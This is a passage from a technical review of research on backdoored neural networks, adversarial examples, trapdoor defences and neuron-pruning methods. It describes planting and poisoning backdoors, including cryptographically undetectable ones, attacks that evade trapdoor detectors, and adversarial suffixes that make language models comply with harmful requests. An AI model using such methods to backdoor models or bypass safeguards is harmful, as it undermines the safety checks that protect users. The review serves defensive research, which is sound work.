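| Input-aware | 40.42 | 28.66 | 1.64 | 0.75 |
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 | 2.64 | 0.90 |

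The two sets of figures are on very different scales, so only the ratios within each paper are comparable. In every row, the backdoored model's adversarial example is either the closer of the two to the triggered image or closer to the triggered image than to its benign counterpart. Niu and colleagues found the same ordering on GTSRB, though the gap was smaller for the input-aware attack (1.06 against 1.45) than for Blend (0.22 against 1.10).

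Both comparisons use the adversarial example from the benign model, and neither paper specifies which network computes that example's features. If the benign network computes them, the distance is between activation vectors from two separately trained networks. Neurons in the same position in the two networks have no particular relation to each other, so the distance could be large whatever the images showed. If the backdoored network computes them, the perturbation was designed to fool a different model and may not fool this one. Many of the images would then have the features of their correct class, which alone would put them far from the triggered images.

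The larger problem is that the labels differ. Nearly all triggered images have the target label, as do over 40% of the adversarial examples from the backdoored model, but only about a tenth of those from the benign model. If features mostly reflect the label, the backdoored model's adversarial examples will be closer to the triggered images on average, regardless of whether the backdoor neurons play a part.

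A rough calculation shows how the share of adversarial examples with the target label affects their average distance to triggered images. Suppose the features of two images are a distance d apart when their labels differ and 0.1d apart when their labels match. If a share q of the adversarial examples has the target label, the average distance is 0.1qd + (1 − q)d. This is 0.90d when q is 11% and 0.64d when q is 40%, so the second distance is 71% of the first. The measured ratio for the input-aware attack, 28.66 to 40.42, is also 71%.

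The match is partly luck, since s is a guess, but it shows that a resemblance of this size can arise without backdoor neurons. WaNet is harder to explain by class membership, because its distance fell to 33%. Even if images with the same label had identical features, q would have to be at least 71% to produce that. The true share may well be that high, since the papers give 40% only as a minimum. Reporting the share for each backdoor attack alongside the distances would help separate the two explanations.

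Neither paper includes the control with clean photographs of the target class. Both come close with a t-SNE plot, which flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Adversarial examples, triggered images and real members of the target class lie along the same band in these plots. Mu and colleagues and Niu and colleagues take this as support for their view. But class membership also predicts this pattern, and neither group measured whether adversarial examples are closer to the triggered images than to the real ones.

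The adversarial examples that miss the target label would be even more useful. There may be thousands of them in a sample of 10,000, and a shared label can't explain any resemblance they have to triggered images. If the attack tends to activate backdoor neurons, many of these examples should still show some extra activation there, even though they ended up with a different label. A related test is to run targeted attacks on the backdoored network towards each of the other labels. If the resulting examples resembled triggered images as much as those aimed at the target label do, the resemblance could not come from the label.

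### From similar features to the same neurons

Even with these controls, a distance between whole feature vectors could not show that two images activate the same neurons. The distance sums squared differences over all the features (512 in a standard ResNet-18), so it does not identify which features differ. Two images could be close overall and still differ in the ten neurons that carry the backdoor, or nearly match on those ten and be far apart because of the rest.

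For WaNet, the distance drops from 48.13 to 15.85, which reduces the squared distance by about 89%. That could come from a moderate change in most of the 512 features or a very large change in a few, and the localisation claim holds only if it comes from a few. Anyone with the networks could check by listing the difference for each neuron, but neither paper reports these differences.

The last layer is also the worst place to compare adversarial and triggered images, because the label constrains the activations most there. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) object that earlier comparisons covered only features from this layer. They study vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and pass information between them over many layers. An extra position, the classification token, collects information from the patches, and the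 network uses its final state to predict the label.

At each layer, Karayalçin and colleagues subtracted the activations of a clean image from those of the same image with the trigger. They averaged this difference over many pairs and called the result the backdoor direction. To check that it carries the backdoor, they added it to the activations of clean images at one layer. On average across 33 models, 93.7% of these images received the target label. The direction also shows at which layers the network detects the trigger. Adding it to the classification token alone has almost no effect in the early layers, then starts to work within a span of two or three layers. For one attack with image-specific triggers, this happens around the fifth or sixth of twelve layers.

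Karayalçin and colleagues warn that subtracting the direction in the later layers may just prevent the model from ever predicting the target class. This is the class-membership problem again, because near the output it is hard to distinguish the presence of the trigger from membership in the target class. The middle layers are therefore the best place to compare an adversarial example with a triggered image, since the network has already detected the trigger but its activations don't yet mainly reflect the predicted class.

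Abad and colleagues use the same kind of direction in convolutional networks and reach a conclusion closer to the hypothesis. Their untargeted attacks avoided the target label, but when they aimed PGD at that label, the perturbations moved the features along the backdoor direction. They infer that ordinary targeted attacks can reach the same "backdoor region" of feature space as the trigger.

The inference is partly circular. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all feature vectors that the classifier gives the target label, so every successful targeted attack ends up there by definition, as does every ordinary photograph of the target class. They also find that moving along the backdoor direction raises the target label's score a great deal and the other scores very little, so any successful push towards the target class probably has a component along that direction. A useful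 comparison would be the direction from ordinary photographs to real photographs of the target class. If adversarial perturbations follow the backdoor direction more closely than this one, the attack is exploiting the backdoor in particular.

### Comparing the two kinds of image layer by layer

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an older study, made several comparisons that Mu and colleagues left out, but its purpose was to test whether methods for detecting adversarial examples also detect triggered images. Jin, Zhang and colleagues planted BadNets-style backdoors in handwritten-digit and face classifiers, used an existing backdoored traffic-sign classifier, and made adversarial examples with the C&W attack. It isn't entirely clear that they made these examples on the backdoored networks, but their C&W results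 differ between two face classifiers that share a dataset and have different triggers, which suggests that they did.

To follow an image through the network, Jin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, using only clean images. The classifier gives an image the label of the clean images with the most similar activations at that layer. For a clean image, this label is mostly correct throughout the network. For both adversarial and triggered images, it starts close to the original class and switches to the wrong one in the deeper layers. Adversarial and triggered images were very hard to tell apart by this measure.

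This is only weak support for the equivalence claim, because the measure records only which class an image resembles at each layer. Any image that looks like one class but is classified as another has to switch at some layer, and two images can switch at the same layer through entirely different neurons.

The other measures separated triggered images from adversarial examples. Jin and colleagues made 100 copies of each network, added random noise to the weights of the fully connected layers in each copy, and counted how often an image's label changed. A little noise changed the labels of most adversarial examples in many of the copies, but triggered and clean images kept theirs. With more noise, most clean images also changed label, but triggered images still did not.

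Some of this contrast comes from the choice of attack. C&W looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so the image ends up just across the decision boundary. A trigger has to work on every image, so it moves most of them far past the boundary. PGD with a generous budget might produce adversarial examples that are as stable as triggered images. Still, the smallest successful perturbations don't fully work like the trigger, because their effect on the network is less stable.

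Jin and colleagues also made a comparison that comes close to the missing control for class membership. In the last hidden layer, they measured how densely clean training images with the same predicted label surround a given image. Triggered images and adversarial examples both lay in sparser regions than clean images. The paper reports the difference as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the measure ranks a random manipulated image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was higher for triggered images than for adversarial examples on traffic signs (0.99 against 0.80), digits (1.00 against 0.85) and faces with a square trigger (1.00 against 0.81). It was lower only on faces with a watermark spread over the whole picture (0.71 against 0.78).

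These figures fit neither explanation well. In three of the four networks, triggered images are almost perfectly distinguishable from real members of the target class, so sharing a label does not make their features the same. Adversarial examples are also distinguishable, but less so. If they reached the target class by the trigger's route, they would probably stand out about as much as triggered images do. This evidence is indirect, because Jin and colleagues did not measure the distance between triggered and adversarial images, and not all the adversarial examples had the target label. But the study did compare them with clean images of the same predicted class, and the results do not support the equivalence claim.

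### Attacks that start from triggered images

One can also run the experiment in reverse, by attacking an image that already carries the trigger. Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (AAAI 2025), did this for six backdoors: BadNets, Blend, SIG, WaNet, the input-aware attack and Trojan, which derives its trigger from the network itself. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-18 on each poisoned set, and ran PGD on clean and triggered images until the predicted label changed.

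Triggered images needed more attack steps than clean ones to change their label for all six backdoors, and the gap was wider for WaNet, Trojan and the input-aware attack than for BadNets and Blend. When the label changed, it went back to the image's true class in at least 40% of cases, for example from "aeroplane" to "frog" for a triggered image of a frog.

Yin and colleagues, citing Mu and colleagues, speculate that the successful attack has "escaped the backdoor neurons", so that the network relies more on the picture itself, but they did not measure any neurons. They offer a simpler reason for the number of steps, which is that the network has learned a strong link between the trigger and the target label, so it classifies triggered images easily and their gradients are small.

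The second half of that reason does not fit the attack they describe. Their version of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves by a fixed amount however small the gradient is. If the attack needs more steps, either the boundary is further away or the attack takes a less direct path to it. But the basic idea still holds. A trigger gives the target label a large lead over the others, and the attack needs more steps to overcome it. Jin and colleagues found that triggered images were exceptionally stable under noise in the weights, which is consistent with this idea. Showing that backdoor neurons add anything to this effect would require comparing triggered images with clean ones that the network classifies with an equally large lead.

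The return to the true label also has a simple explanation. The 11% baseline is wrong here because a frog with a patch in the corner still looks like a frog. If the trigger mainly raises the score for "aeroplane" and leaves the other scores roughly unchanged, "frog" will be in second place, and an attack that lowers the aeroplane score enough will usually make "frog" the top label. 40% may even be on the low side. Yin and colleagues include a t-SNE plot in which triggered images form one cluster before the attack and scatter to their true classes afterwards, but since features follow labels, the plot mostly shows the same label change again.

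SIG poisons training images that already belong to the target class, so an adversarial attack that changes their label cannot restore the true one. The SIG result therefore requires either triggered images from other classes or a version of SIG that changes labels.

The results of Yin and colleagues can also hold for networks on which Mu and colleagues' clustering fails. A backdoor neuron that is inactive on clean images is active on triggered ones, where it does pass a gradient back to the pixels. In the two-input example with the threshold at 0.5, the gradient of the margin changes from (1, 0) at the clean image to (1, −4) at the triggered one, so PGD starting from the triggered image works mostly by reducing the neuron's activation. Attacks on the same network could thus return triggered images to their true labels, as Yin and colleagues observed, and show no preference for the target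 label when they start from clean images, as Abad and colleagues observed. Attacks on triggered images are therefore weak evidence about the selection claim, which is about where attacks go when the trigger is absent.

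## Backdoors planted on purpose to attract attacks

Mu and colleagues attacked networks that already had backdoors and then looked for resemblances. A stricter test is to plant a backdoor, predict what attacks will look like inside the network, and only then run them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) had already done this in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* to detect adversarial examples. The paper shares some authors with *Neural Cleanse*, as well as its picture of a backdoor as a shortcut. If attacks tend to take such shortcuts, a model's owner can plant one and watch for inputs that use it. Shan and colleagues called the planted shortcut a trapdoor and compared it to a honeypot, a decoy that defenders of a computer network leave exposed to intruders.

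### How the defence works

The owner first chooses which labels to protect. To protect "aeroplane", the owner picks a small square of the image and a random pattern δ, and replaces each pixel value x inside the square with 0.9x + 0.1δ. This changes a pixel by at most about 25 of 255 brightness levels, so the trapdoor is much fainter than a typical BadNets patch. Training then minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ·ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ))

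where F is the network, Δ the trapdoor and y_t the protected label. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images, and the second is the loss for failing to give trapdoored images the protected label. An owner who wants to protect every label plants a different trapdoor for each one, made of five 3-by-3 squares scattered over the image.

After training, the owner records the trapdoor's signature S, which is the average of the penultimate features g(x + Δ) over many trapdoored images. When the network classifies a new image x, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's features and the signature for the predicted label, g(x)·S / (‖g(x)‖‖S‖). This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The detector flags the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets using clean images. For a false-positive rate of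 5%, the threshold is the value that 95% of the clean images' similarities fall below.

### What the theorem assumes

The paper's abstract promises a proof that trapdoors shape attacks so that adversarial examples have features very similar to those of trapdoored images. The theorem itself takes that similarity as a premise. It makes two assumptions:

- The trapdoor sends an image to the protected label with probability at least 1 − μ, where μ is small.
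- The features of the adversarial example and of the trapdoored image have a cosine similarity close to 1.

It concludes that the attack also reaches the protected label with probability at least 1 − μ. This conclusion depends on the second assumption, which is exactly what must be true for the defence to work. Given that assumption, the conclusion is unsurprising, because the last layer computes the label from those features.

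A second theorem covers attackers whose images come from a different distribution from the owner's. If the two distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event), the attack's guaranteed minimum success rate becomes 1 − (μ + ρ), or 92% when μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05. Like the first theorem, this one assumes similar features.

According to the proof, attacks might follow the trapdoor because adding Δ changes the label, which makes the direction from x towards x + Δ the main gradient for reaching that label. But the label at x + Δ does not determine the slope at the clean image x, as the earlier two-input classifier with its threshold at 0.5 shows.

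Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't prove attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments for evidence of this. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) nevertheless credits them with an analytical proof that trapdoors shape the attacks.

### Detection rates

Shan and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10 and a collection of faces of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. They ran six attacks, all targeted at a protected label. Besides FGSM, PGD and C&W, these were:

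- Elastic Net, a relative of C&W that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.
- BPDA, which replaces any part of a network that lacks a usable gradient with a smooth approximation.
- SPSA, which estimates the slope from the network's response to small random changes and needs no gradient.

The table shows the share of adversarial examples detected at a 5% false-positive rate when every label had a trapdoor, and the clean accuracy without and with the trapdoors.

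| Dataset | C&W | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.20% | 98.00% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.88% → 98.76% |
| GTSRB | 95.62% | 96.51% | 98.11% | 97.63% | 97.15% | 98.30% | 97.34% → 96.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.20% | 95.04% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.31% → 87.36% |
| YouTube Face | 93.96% | 100% | 96.07% | 96.67% | 97.42% | 100% | 97.31% → 95.91% |

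With a false-positive rate of 2%, the detection rate was still at least 88.3%. Protecting one label at a time gave similar results, with detection rates above 93.75% at a 5% false-positive rate and above 89% at 2%. A few of these values differ slightly elsewhere in the paper, such as 94% for C&W on CIFAR-10, but the differences are too small to affect the argument.

This is better evidence than the feature distances that Mu and colleagues measured afterwards. Shan and colleagues derived the signature and the threshold from clean and trapdoored images alone, so they made their prediction before the attacks, and it could have failed. They also controlled the supposed cause by moving the single trapdoor from label to label (using a random 100 of the 1,283 faces), and detection worked for each. Detection failed on traffic signs when trapdoored images numbered less than about 3% of the clean ones,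 which was too few for the network to learn the trapdoor.

The PGD results also suggest that an attack doesn't have to copy the trapdoor. PGD could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, while the trapdoor changes some by about 25. Most of these attacks must therefore have used a fainter pattern, probably spread over more of the image, that had a similar effect on the features.

But all the attacks were targeted, so they test only part of the selection claim. They cannot show that untargeted attacks tend to produce a planted label, a result that Mu and colleagues later reported and Abad and colleagues failed to reproduce.

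### Whether a shared label explains the similarity

Successful attacks and trapdoored images share a label, so the class-membership explanation predicts some similarity between them even if the trapdoor doesn't shape the attacks. As a control, Shan and colleagues tested a traffic-sign network without trapdoors and found that adversarial examples were about as similar to the signature as clean images were. They took this to confirm that the trapdoor shapes the attacks.

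The control doesn't rule out class membership as the explanation, though. In a network without the trapdoor, an image carrying the pattern normally keeps its original label. The signature is then an average over many classes, and an attack aimed at one class wouldn't be expected to produce it. This control, too, leaves out real members of the target class.

Another apparent control has a similar problem. Shan and colleagues trained a copy of the traffic-sign network to forget its trapdoor and computed attacks on the copy. The detector caught only 7.42% of these adversarial examples, slightly above its 5% false-positive rate. But at most 4.7% of them reached the intended label on the trapdoored network. We would therefore expect most of them to look unlike the signature even if the resemblance came only from being classified in the target class.

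The false-positive rates are more informative, because even a crude detector that flags every image the network classifies as the protected label would catch every successful attack. Its false-positive rate would be about 10% with ten equally common classes, 2.3% on average with 43 traffic signs and less than 0.1% with 1,283 faces. A false-positive rate of 5% is therefore unimpressive on signs and faces when only one label has a trapdoor.

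The detection rate is much more informative on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where each class makes up about a tenth of the clean images. Even if every false positive came from the protected class, a false-positive rate of 2% would put at most 20% of that class's clean images above the threshold. More than 89% of the adversarial examples aimed at the class were above it. Most of them therefore resembled the trapdoored images more closely than most clean images in the class did, and a shared label alone cannot explain that difference.

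Defending all labels at once gives this comparison directly, because the detector checks each clean image against the signature for its own predicted label. If the false-positive rate under this procedure is 5%, about 95% of clean images fall below the threshold for similarity to their class's trapdoor signature, and at least 93.96% of adversarial examples exceed it. But Shan and colleagues set each threshold with "known benign images" and do not specify which classes the images came from. If they used images from all classes, the false-positive rate in actual use could be well above 5%, especially with many labels. The calculation for MNIST and CIFAR-10 holds either way.

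The resemblance also appears well before the output. The traffic-sign network has six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and the detector caught more than 96% of C&W attacks on it when it used any layer after the first two. Class membership is a weaker explanation for the resemblance in the earlier of these layers.

These results give little support to the localisation claim. Shan and colleagues could build a working signature for the traffic-sign network from about 900 neurons picked at random from the later layers, and they found the same on other networks. This suggests that the backdoor's trace is spread widely through the network. A few neurons might still cause the backdoor and pass their effect on to the others, but comparing signatures cannot identify them.

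### Attackers who know about the trapdoor

The attackers in these experiments could see the network's weights but knew nothing of the defence. Shan and colleagues then tried several ways to get around it. In one, an attacker who could only query the network trained a substitute to imitate it and attacked the substitute. The trapdoor carried over to the substitute, and the detector caught more than 95% of the resulting examples. An earlier version of the paper describes two attempts to search more carefully or to avoid very small perturbations, which also largely failed.

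After the paper's acceptance, Nicholas Carlini, who specialises in testing such defences, designed two stronger attacks that seek a misclassification while avoiding the trapdoor's signature. The first requires exact knowledge of the trapdoor, while the second estimates the signature. Shan and colleagues concede that both "effectively break" the basic defence. On MNIST, the first attack succeeded undetected nearly 90% of the time. Checking only a random 5% of the neurons, and changing the selection unpredictably, reduced this to about 40%. Planting more trapdoors for each label helped only slightly.

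This rules out a strong form of the equivalence claim, that every successful attack on a backdoored network acts like the trigger. The network still has other weaknesses, and an attacker who looks for them can find an attack that produces the same label without acting like the trigger.

The same failure counts against the class-membership explanation. Carlini's adversarial examples had the protected label but mostly fell below the similarity threshold, so an image can have that label without its features resembling the signature. Standard attacks could also have found such images, yet they almost always ended up near the trapdoor. That is hard to explain unless the trapdoor really does attract attacks, at least on MNIST, where Carlini's attacks were tested.

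### Lures for other kinds of attack

Later researchers have mostly used trapdoors against threats other than adversarial examples. *Trap-MID* (2024) uses them against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data, such as a person's face, by searching for inputs that the network assigns to a given label. This search is also an optimisation guided by the network's predictions, so a planted shortcut might mislead it in the same way.

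*HoneypotNet* (2025) addresses model extraction, in which an attacker copies a network using its answers to queries. The defender wants the copy to inherit a backdoor, but attackers mostly copy the network's main function and tend to miss a backdoor unrelated to it. *HoneypotNet* therefore uses a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger and trains an added layer to respond to it. This reverses the trapdoor idea, which is to plant a trigger and expect attacks to resemble it. The need to start from an adversarial pattern suggests that copies do not inherit planted patterns as reliably as the substitute models of Shan and colleagues did.

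*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It defends against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of often meaningless text that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that the model complies. The attacker optimises the suffix to lower a loss, which is low when a compliant answer is likely. Du and colleagues choose "trap" tokens (tokens are the units of text a model processes) and fine-tune the model so that suffixes containing them have a lower attack loss than random ones. An optimiser should then move towards suffixes that contain traps, and either stall or produce one that the defender can recognise. By their own measurements, attacks succeeded less than 0.01% of the time, and the average tracing success rate was 87.9%. They also report that the defence still works when the attacker knows the traps, unlike the basic trapdoors of Shan and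 colleagues.

The low success rate is weak evidence that the traps attract anything. If L(S′) is the attack loss with a trap suffix and L(S) the loss with a random one, two terms in the training objective are

max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + γ) and l_safe − L(S′)

where γ is a margin and l_safe a constant. The first term favours a lower loss on traps than on random suffixes, and the second favours a high loss on traps. Training can satisfy both by raising the loss on all suffixes and raising it slightly less on traps. That would make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general, which could defeat the attacks even if no optimiser ever moved towards a trap. The tracing rate is more relevant to the selection claim, but it needs a baseline, namely how often suffixes optimised against the unmodified model pass the same test.

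### Shortcuts that attacks do not find

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, object that attacks will not necessarily move towards a region of misclassified images just because it is nearby. They built a model that arguably meets the training goals for a trapdoor but does not attract attacks. It combines a classifier with a decoder for digital watermarks, which are faint marks hidden in an image, and the decoder's weight depends on the watermark's strength. The decoder presumably has almost no influence on an unmarked image, so the gradient does not point towards the shortcut. A neuron that is inactive on clean images causes the same problem.

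Their alternative is to shape the gradient directly. They add the decoder's output to the classifier's with a constant weight, so the decoder contributes to the gradient at every image. They call the points the gradient then leads towards "attractors", and they checked that the gradients at ordinary test images tend to point towards the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD still fooled the combined model on 94.6% of images, but the detector caught them all. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 90.1% to 90.0%. Among 18 attacks not designed to evade the detector, the most successful escaped detection on 18.1% of images. The results suggest that attacks follow the slope at the starting image, which a backdoor may or may not change.

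Cryptographic backdoors show even more clearly that a shortcut can exist without attacks finding it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that let a malicious trainer change the label of any input with a tiny perturbation, but only with a secret key. For inputs with d dimensions, the perturbation's size is about d^ε for some small ε, compared with about √d for naturally occurring adversarial examples. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 2 compared with 55. An attacker without the key cannot use this shortcut, although the geometrical argument predicts that it should attract every attack.

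*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a large class of deep networks. Even someone who can read all the weights cannot reliably tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The backdoor produces an unusual type of adversarial example, in which two very different inputs give almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find any such example without the backdoor. The result therefore does not cover the small, label-changing perturbations that PGD searches for, but it is another case of a backdoor that gives an optimiser no usable signal.

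Ordinary poisoning doesn't hide a backdoor in this way, but it isn't designed to make one easy to find. Shan and colleagues trained their networks to react to a faint pattern, so the neurons involved had to respond to weak signals that a small perturbation can produce. Neurons trained on a bright BadNets patch need not respond to such weak signals. Trapdoors are therefore a favourable case for the selection claim, and their high detection rates may overstate how strongly an attacker's own backdoor attracts adversarial attacks.

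## Finding backdoor neurons and removing them

Testing whether attacks activate the backdoor neurons requires knowing which neurons those are. Researchers have proposed several definitions, mostly to remove the neurons and repair the network. Some definitions require the trigger, so they suit experiments in which the researcher planted the backdoor. Others use only what a defender would have, usually the network and a few clean images.

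### Definitions that require the trigger

The simplest measure is the trigger-activated change (TAC), from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022). For neuron i in layer l, with activation f_{l,i}(x) on an image x and a trigger δ, it is

TAC_{l,i}(x) = f_{l,i}(x + δ) − f_{l,i}(x)

Averaging this over many clean images gives one number per neuron. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute TAC, so it is mainly used to judge other methods. It is imperfect for that purpose because it measures how a neuron reacts to the trigger, not whether that reaction changes the label. Near the output, TAC is also high for neurons that merely represent the target class.

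*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, defines backdoor neurons by what happens when someone prunes them, which means setting their weights to zero. The backdoor loss L_bd(F) of a network F is its average cross-entropy loss on triggered images, measured against their correct labels, so it is high while the backdoor works. The sensitivity of neuron k in layer l is

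L_bd(F) − L_bd(F without neuron k of layer l)

and the backdoor neurons are those whose sensitivity exceeds a threshold τ.

This definition is closer to the localisation claim because it measures how removing a neuron affects the output, but it considers only one neuron at a time. If either of two neurons is enough to set off the backdoor, removing one leaves the backdoor working. Both then have a sensitivity near zero, and neither counts as a backdoor neuron, even though the whole backdoor sits in those two. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one neuron passes the threshold for some τ, and call this a prerequisite for all pruning defences. Pruning methods therefore assume a weak version of the localisation claim, which only their results can justify.

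### Criteria that work without the trigger

**Inactivity on clean data.** Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports the same for face and speech recognition and builds a defence on it. The defender computes each neuron's average activation over n clean images,

(f_{l,k}(x₁) + … + f_{l,k}(xₙ)) / n

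and prunes the neurons in a late convolutional layer in order, starting with the lowest average. The defender then fine-tunes the network, which means training it a little further on clean data, to recover lost accuracy.

**Unusual pre-activation distributions.** A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the non-linear function. For a channel, Zheng and colleagues take the largest such value over all positions in the image. Across clean images these values roughly follow a bell curve. If a share ρ of the training images is poisoned, the values over the whole training set follow a mixture:

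(1 − ρ)·N(μ, σ²) + ρ·N(μ̂, σ̂²)

The two bell curves nearly coincide in an ordinary neuron but lie apart in a backdoor neuron. A defender who has the poisoned training set can rescale each neuron's values to unit variance and compute their differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so a neuron with two separate peaks has lower entropy. The defender prunes the neurons whose entropy is unusually low for their layer.

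A defender without the training set can use batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each channel's values. During training, the network stores the mean m and standard deviation s of these values, and the poisoned images influence both. On a few clean images the defender measures the clean mean μ and standard deviation σ and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two bell curves:

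ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − 1/2

The divergence is zero when the stored and clean values agree. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and the trigger raises its value by 5. The divergence is about 0.28 if 10% of the training data is poisoned but only about 0.012 if 1% is, so a lightly poisoned network could be much harder to diagnose.

Unlike the dormancy criterion, this one can find a backdoor neuron that is also active on clean images. But it can also flag the wrong neurons, because relabelling enlarges the target class (to 19% of the training images in the earlier CIFAR-10 example). Neurons near the output that represent aeroplanes in general will therefore also have stored statistics that differ from the clean ones.

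**High channel Lipschitz constants.** A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. For channel k it is a number C_k such that

|f_k(u) − f_k(v)| ≤ C_k·‖u − v‖

for any two inputs u and v. Zheng and colleagues compute an upper bound on this constant for each channel and prune the channels where it is high. The method needs no images at all. If a trigger changes a channel's input by some amount, the channel's TAC can be at most C_k times that amount, so a channel with a low constant cannot react strongly to a small change. The reverse doesn't follow, since a channel with a high constant may react to something other than the trigger. Zheng and colleagues do find, however, that channels with a large TAC usually have a high constant.

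The Lipschitz constant is also a poor guide to whether an attack will find the channel. It measures the steepest slope anywhere, but a gradient attack depends on the slope at the image where it starts. The trigger neuron in the earlier two-input example has the same constant whether or not it is dormant on the clean image.

**Sensitivity to adversarial changes.** Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), look for neurons that an adversary could exploit by altering the network itself. If a neuron receives the activations h′ from the layer before, they change its output to

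h = φ((1 + p)·w·h′ + (1 + q)·b)

where p and q rescale its weights and its constant by a small proportion. They choose p and q for all neurons together, within a budget [−ε, ε], so as to raise the loss L on clean images as much as possible. This is the same kind of search as PGD, applied to neurons instead of pixels.

To decide which neurons to prune, they give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and minimise

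a·L(m·w, b) + (1 − a)·max L((m + p)·w, (1 + q)·b)

where the maximum is over p and q. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second lowers the masks of neurons that an adversary could use to raise the loss. In their main experiments a is 0.2, and neurons whose mask ends below 0.2 lose their weights. Since the procedure adjusts all the masks together, it can in principle remove two redundant neurons that a one-at-a-time test would miss.

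### What pruning does to the backdoor

Mu and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) on CIFAR-10 when they evaluated their own defence. Fine-Pruning left an attack success rate of 70.66% for BadNets and 99.36% for WaNet, while ANP left 1.66% and 0.62%. Fine-Pruning also lowered clean accuracy more, by 4 to 6 percentage points across five attacks, compared with at most 2.6 points for ANP.

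Other groups have tested the same two methods on the same dataset, and their results differ widely. The table compares the remaining ASR in experiments by Wu and Wang, Mu and colleagues, and Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, 2025).

| Attack | Fine-Pruning: Wu and Wang | Mu and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues | ANP: Wu and Wang | Mu and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues |
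|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.34% | 70.66% | 100.00% | 0.45% | 1.66% | 2.67% |
| Blend | 65.39% | 65.86% | 13.96% | 0.46% | 1.81% | 91.12% |
| SIG | 0.32% | 85.69% | – | 0.28% | 1.27% | – |
| Input-aware | 20.73% | 98.97% | 0.32% | 0.88% | 1.36% | 0.83% |
| WaNet | – | 99.36% | 0.79% | – | 0.62% | 1.48% |

Fine-Pruning either fails completely or succeeds almost completely against WaNet, depending on who ran the test. The fine-tuning step probably explains much of this difference. Iwahana and colleagues pruned only 20% of the neurons and then fine-tuned for 50 epochs (passes through the clean data), so the fine-tuning may have removed the WaNet backdoor whichever neurons carried it. In Wu and Wang's experiments, fine-tuning alone reduced the input-aware attack's success rate to 0.99%, compared with 20.73% for Fine-Pruning, but it also lowered clean accuracy more.

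In Mu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning alone reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 12.80%, while their version of Fine-Pruning left it at 99.36%. The rate should not have stayed that high if their version had included a similar fine-tuning step, so their results are probably closer to a test of pruning dormant neurons on its own. They suggest that dormancy is a poor criterion for choosing which neurons to remove, because pruning the least active ones harmed ordinary classification and still missed most of what the backdoor needed.

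Pruning dormant neurons had no effect on WaNet, and Mu and colleagues had found that adversarial examples on WaNet networks cluster on the target label. Both results fit the idea that the WaNet neurons are partly active on clean images, since a gradient attack can find neurons that are not dormant. This mildly supports the selection claim, though a single backdoor attack proves little. A more direct check would be to plot each backdoor neuron's activation on clean images against how much an untargeted attack raises it.

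The ANP results agree for BadNets and the input-aware attack but not for Blend. Iwahana and colleagues also found that ANP left an ASR of 100% for Trojan and 99.93% for Lira, an attack that learns nearly invisible triggers. They set the budget ε to 0.3, while Wu and Wang used 0.4. On the larger ResNet-50, ANP badly damaged most of the networks, leaving an average clean accuracy of 33.81%. The method evidently depends on its settings, and it may have missed a small set of neurons that another method would find, so its failures don't refute the localisation claim.

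Pruning by Lipschitz constant failed in a different way. Iwahana and colleagues report that on WaNet it lowered clean accuracy to 10.23% and left the ASR at 100%. A network that gave every image the target label would produce almost the same numbers. Pruning had apparently removed channels that ordinary classification needed and made the target label the default.

### What successful pruning shows about localisation

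ANP may lower the ASR by removing neurons that detect the trigger, or by removing neurons that produce the target label in general. In the second case, the lower ASR would not be evidence about backdoor neurons. Clean accuracy partly constrains this second explanation, because a CIFAR-10 network that never gave the target label would lose about 10 points, much more than Mu and colleagues observed.

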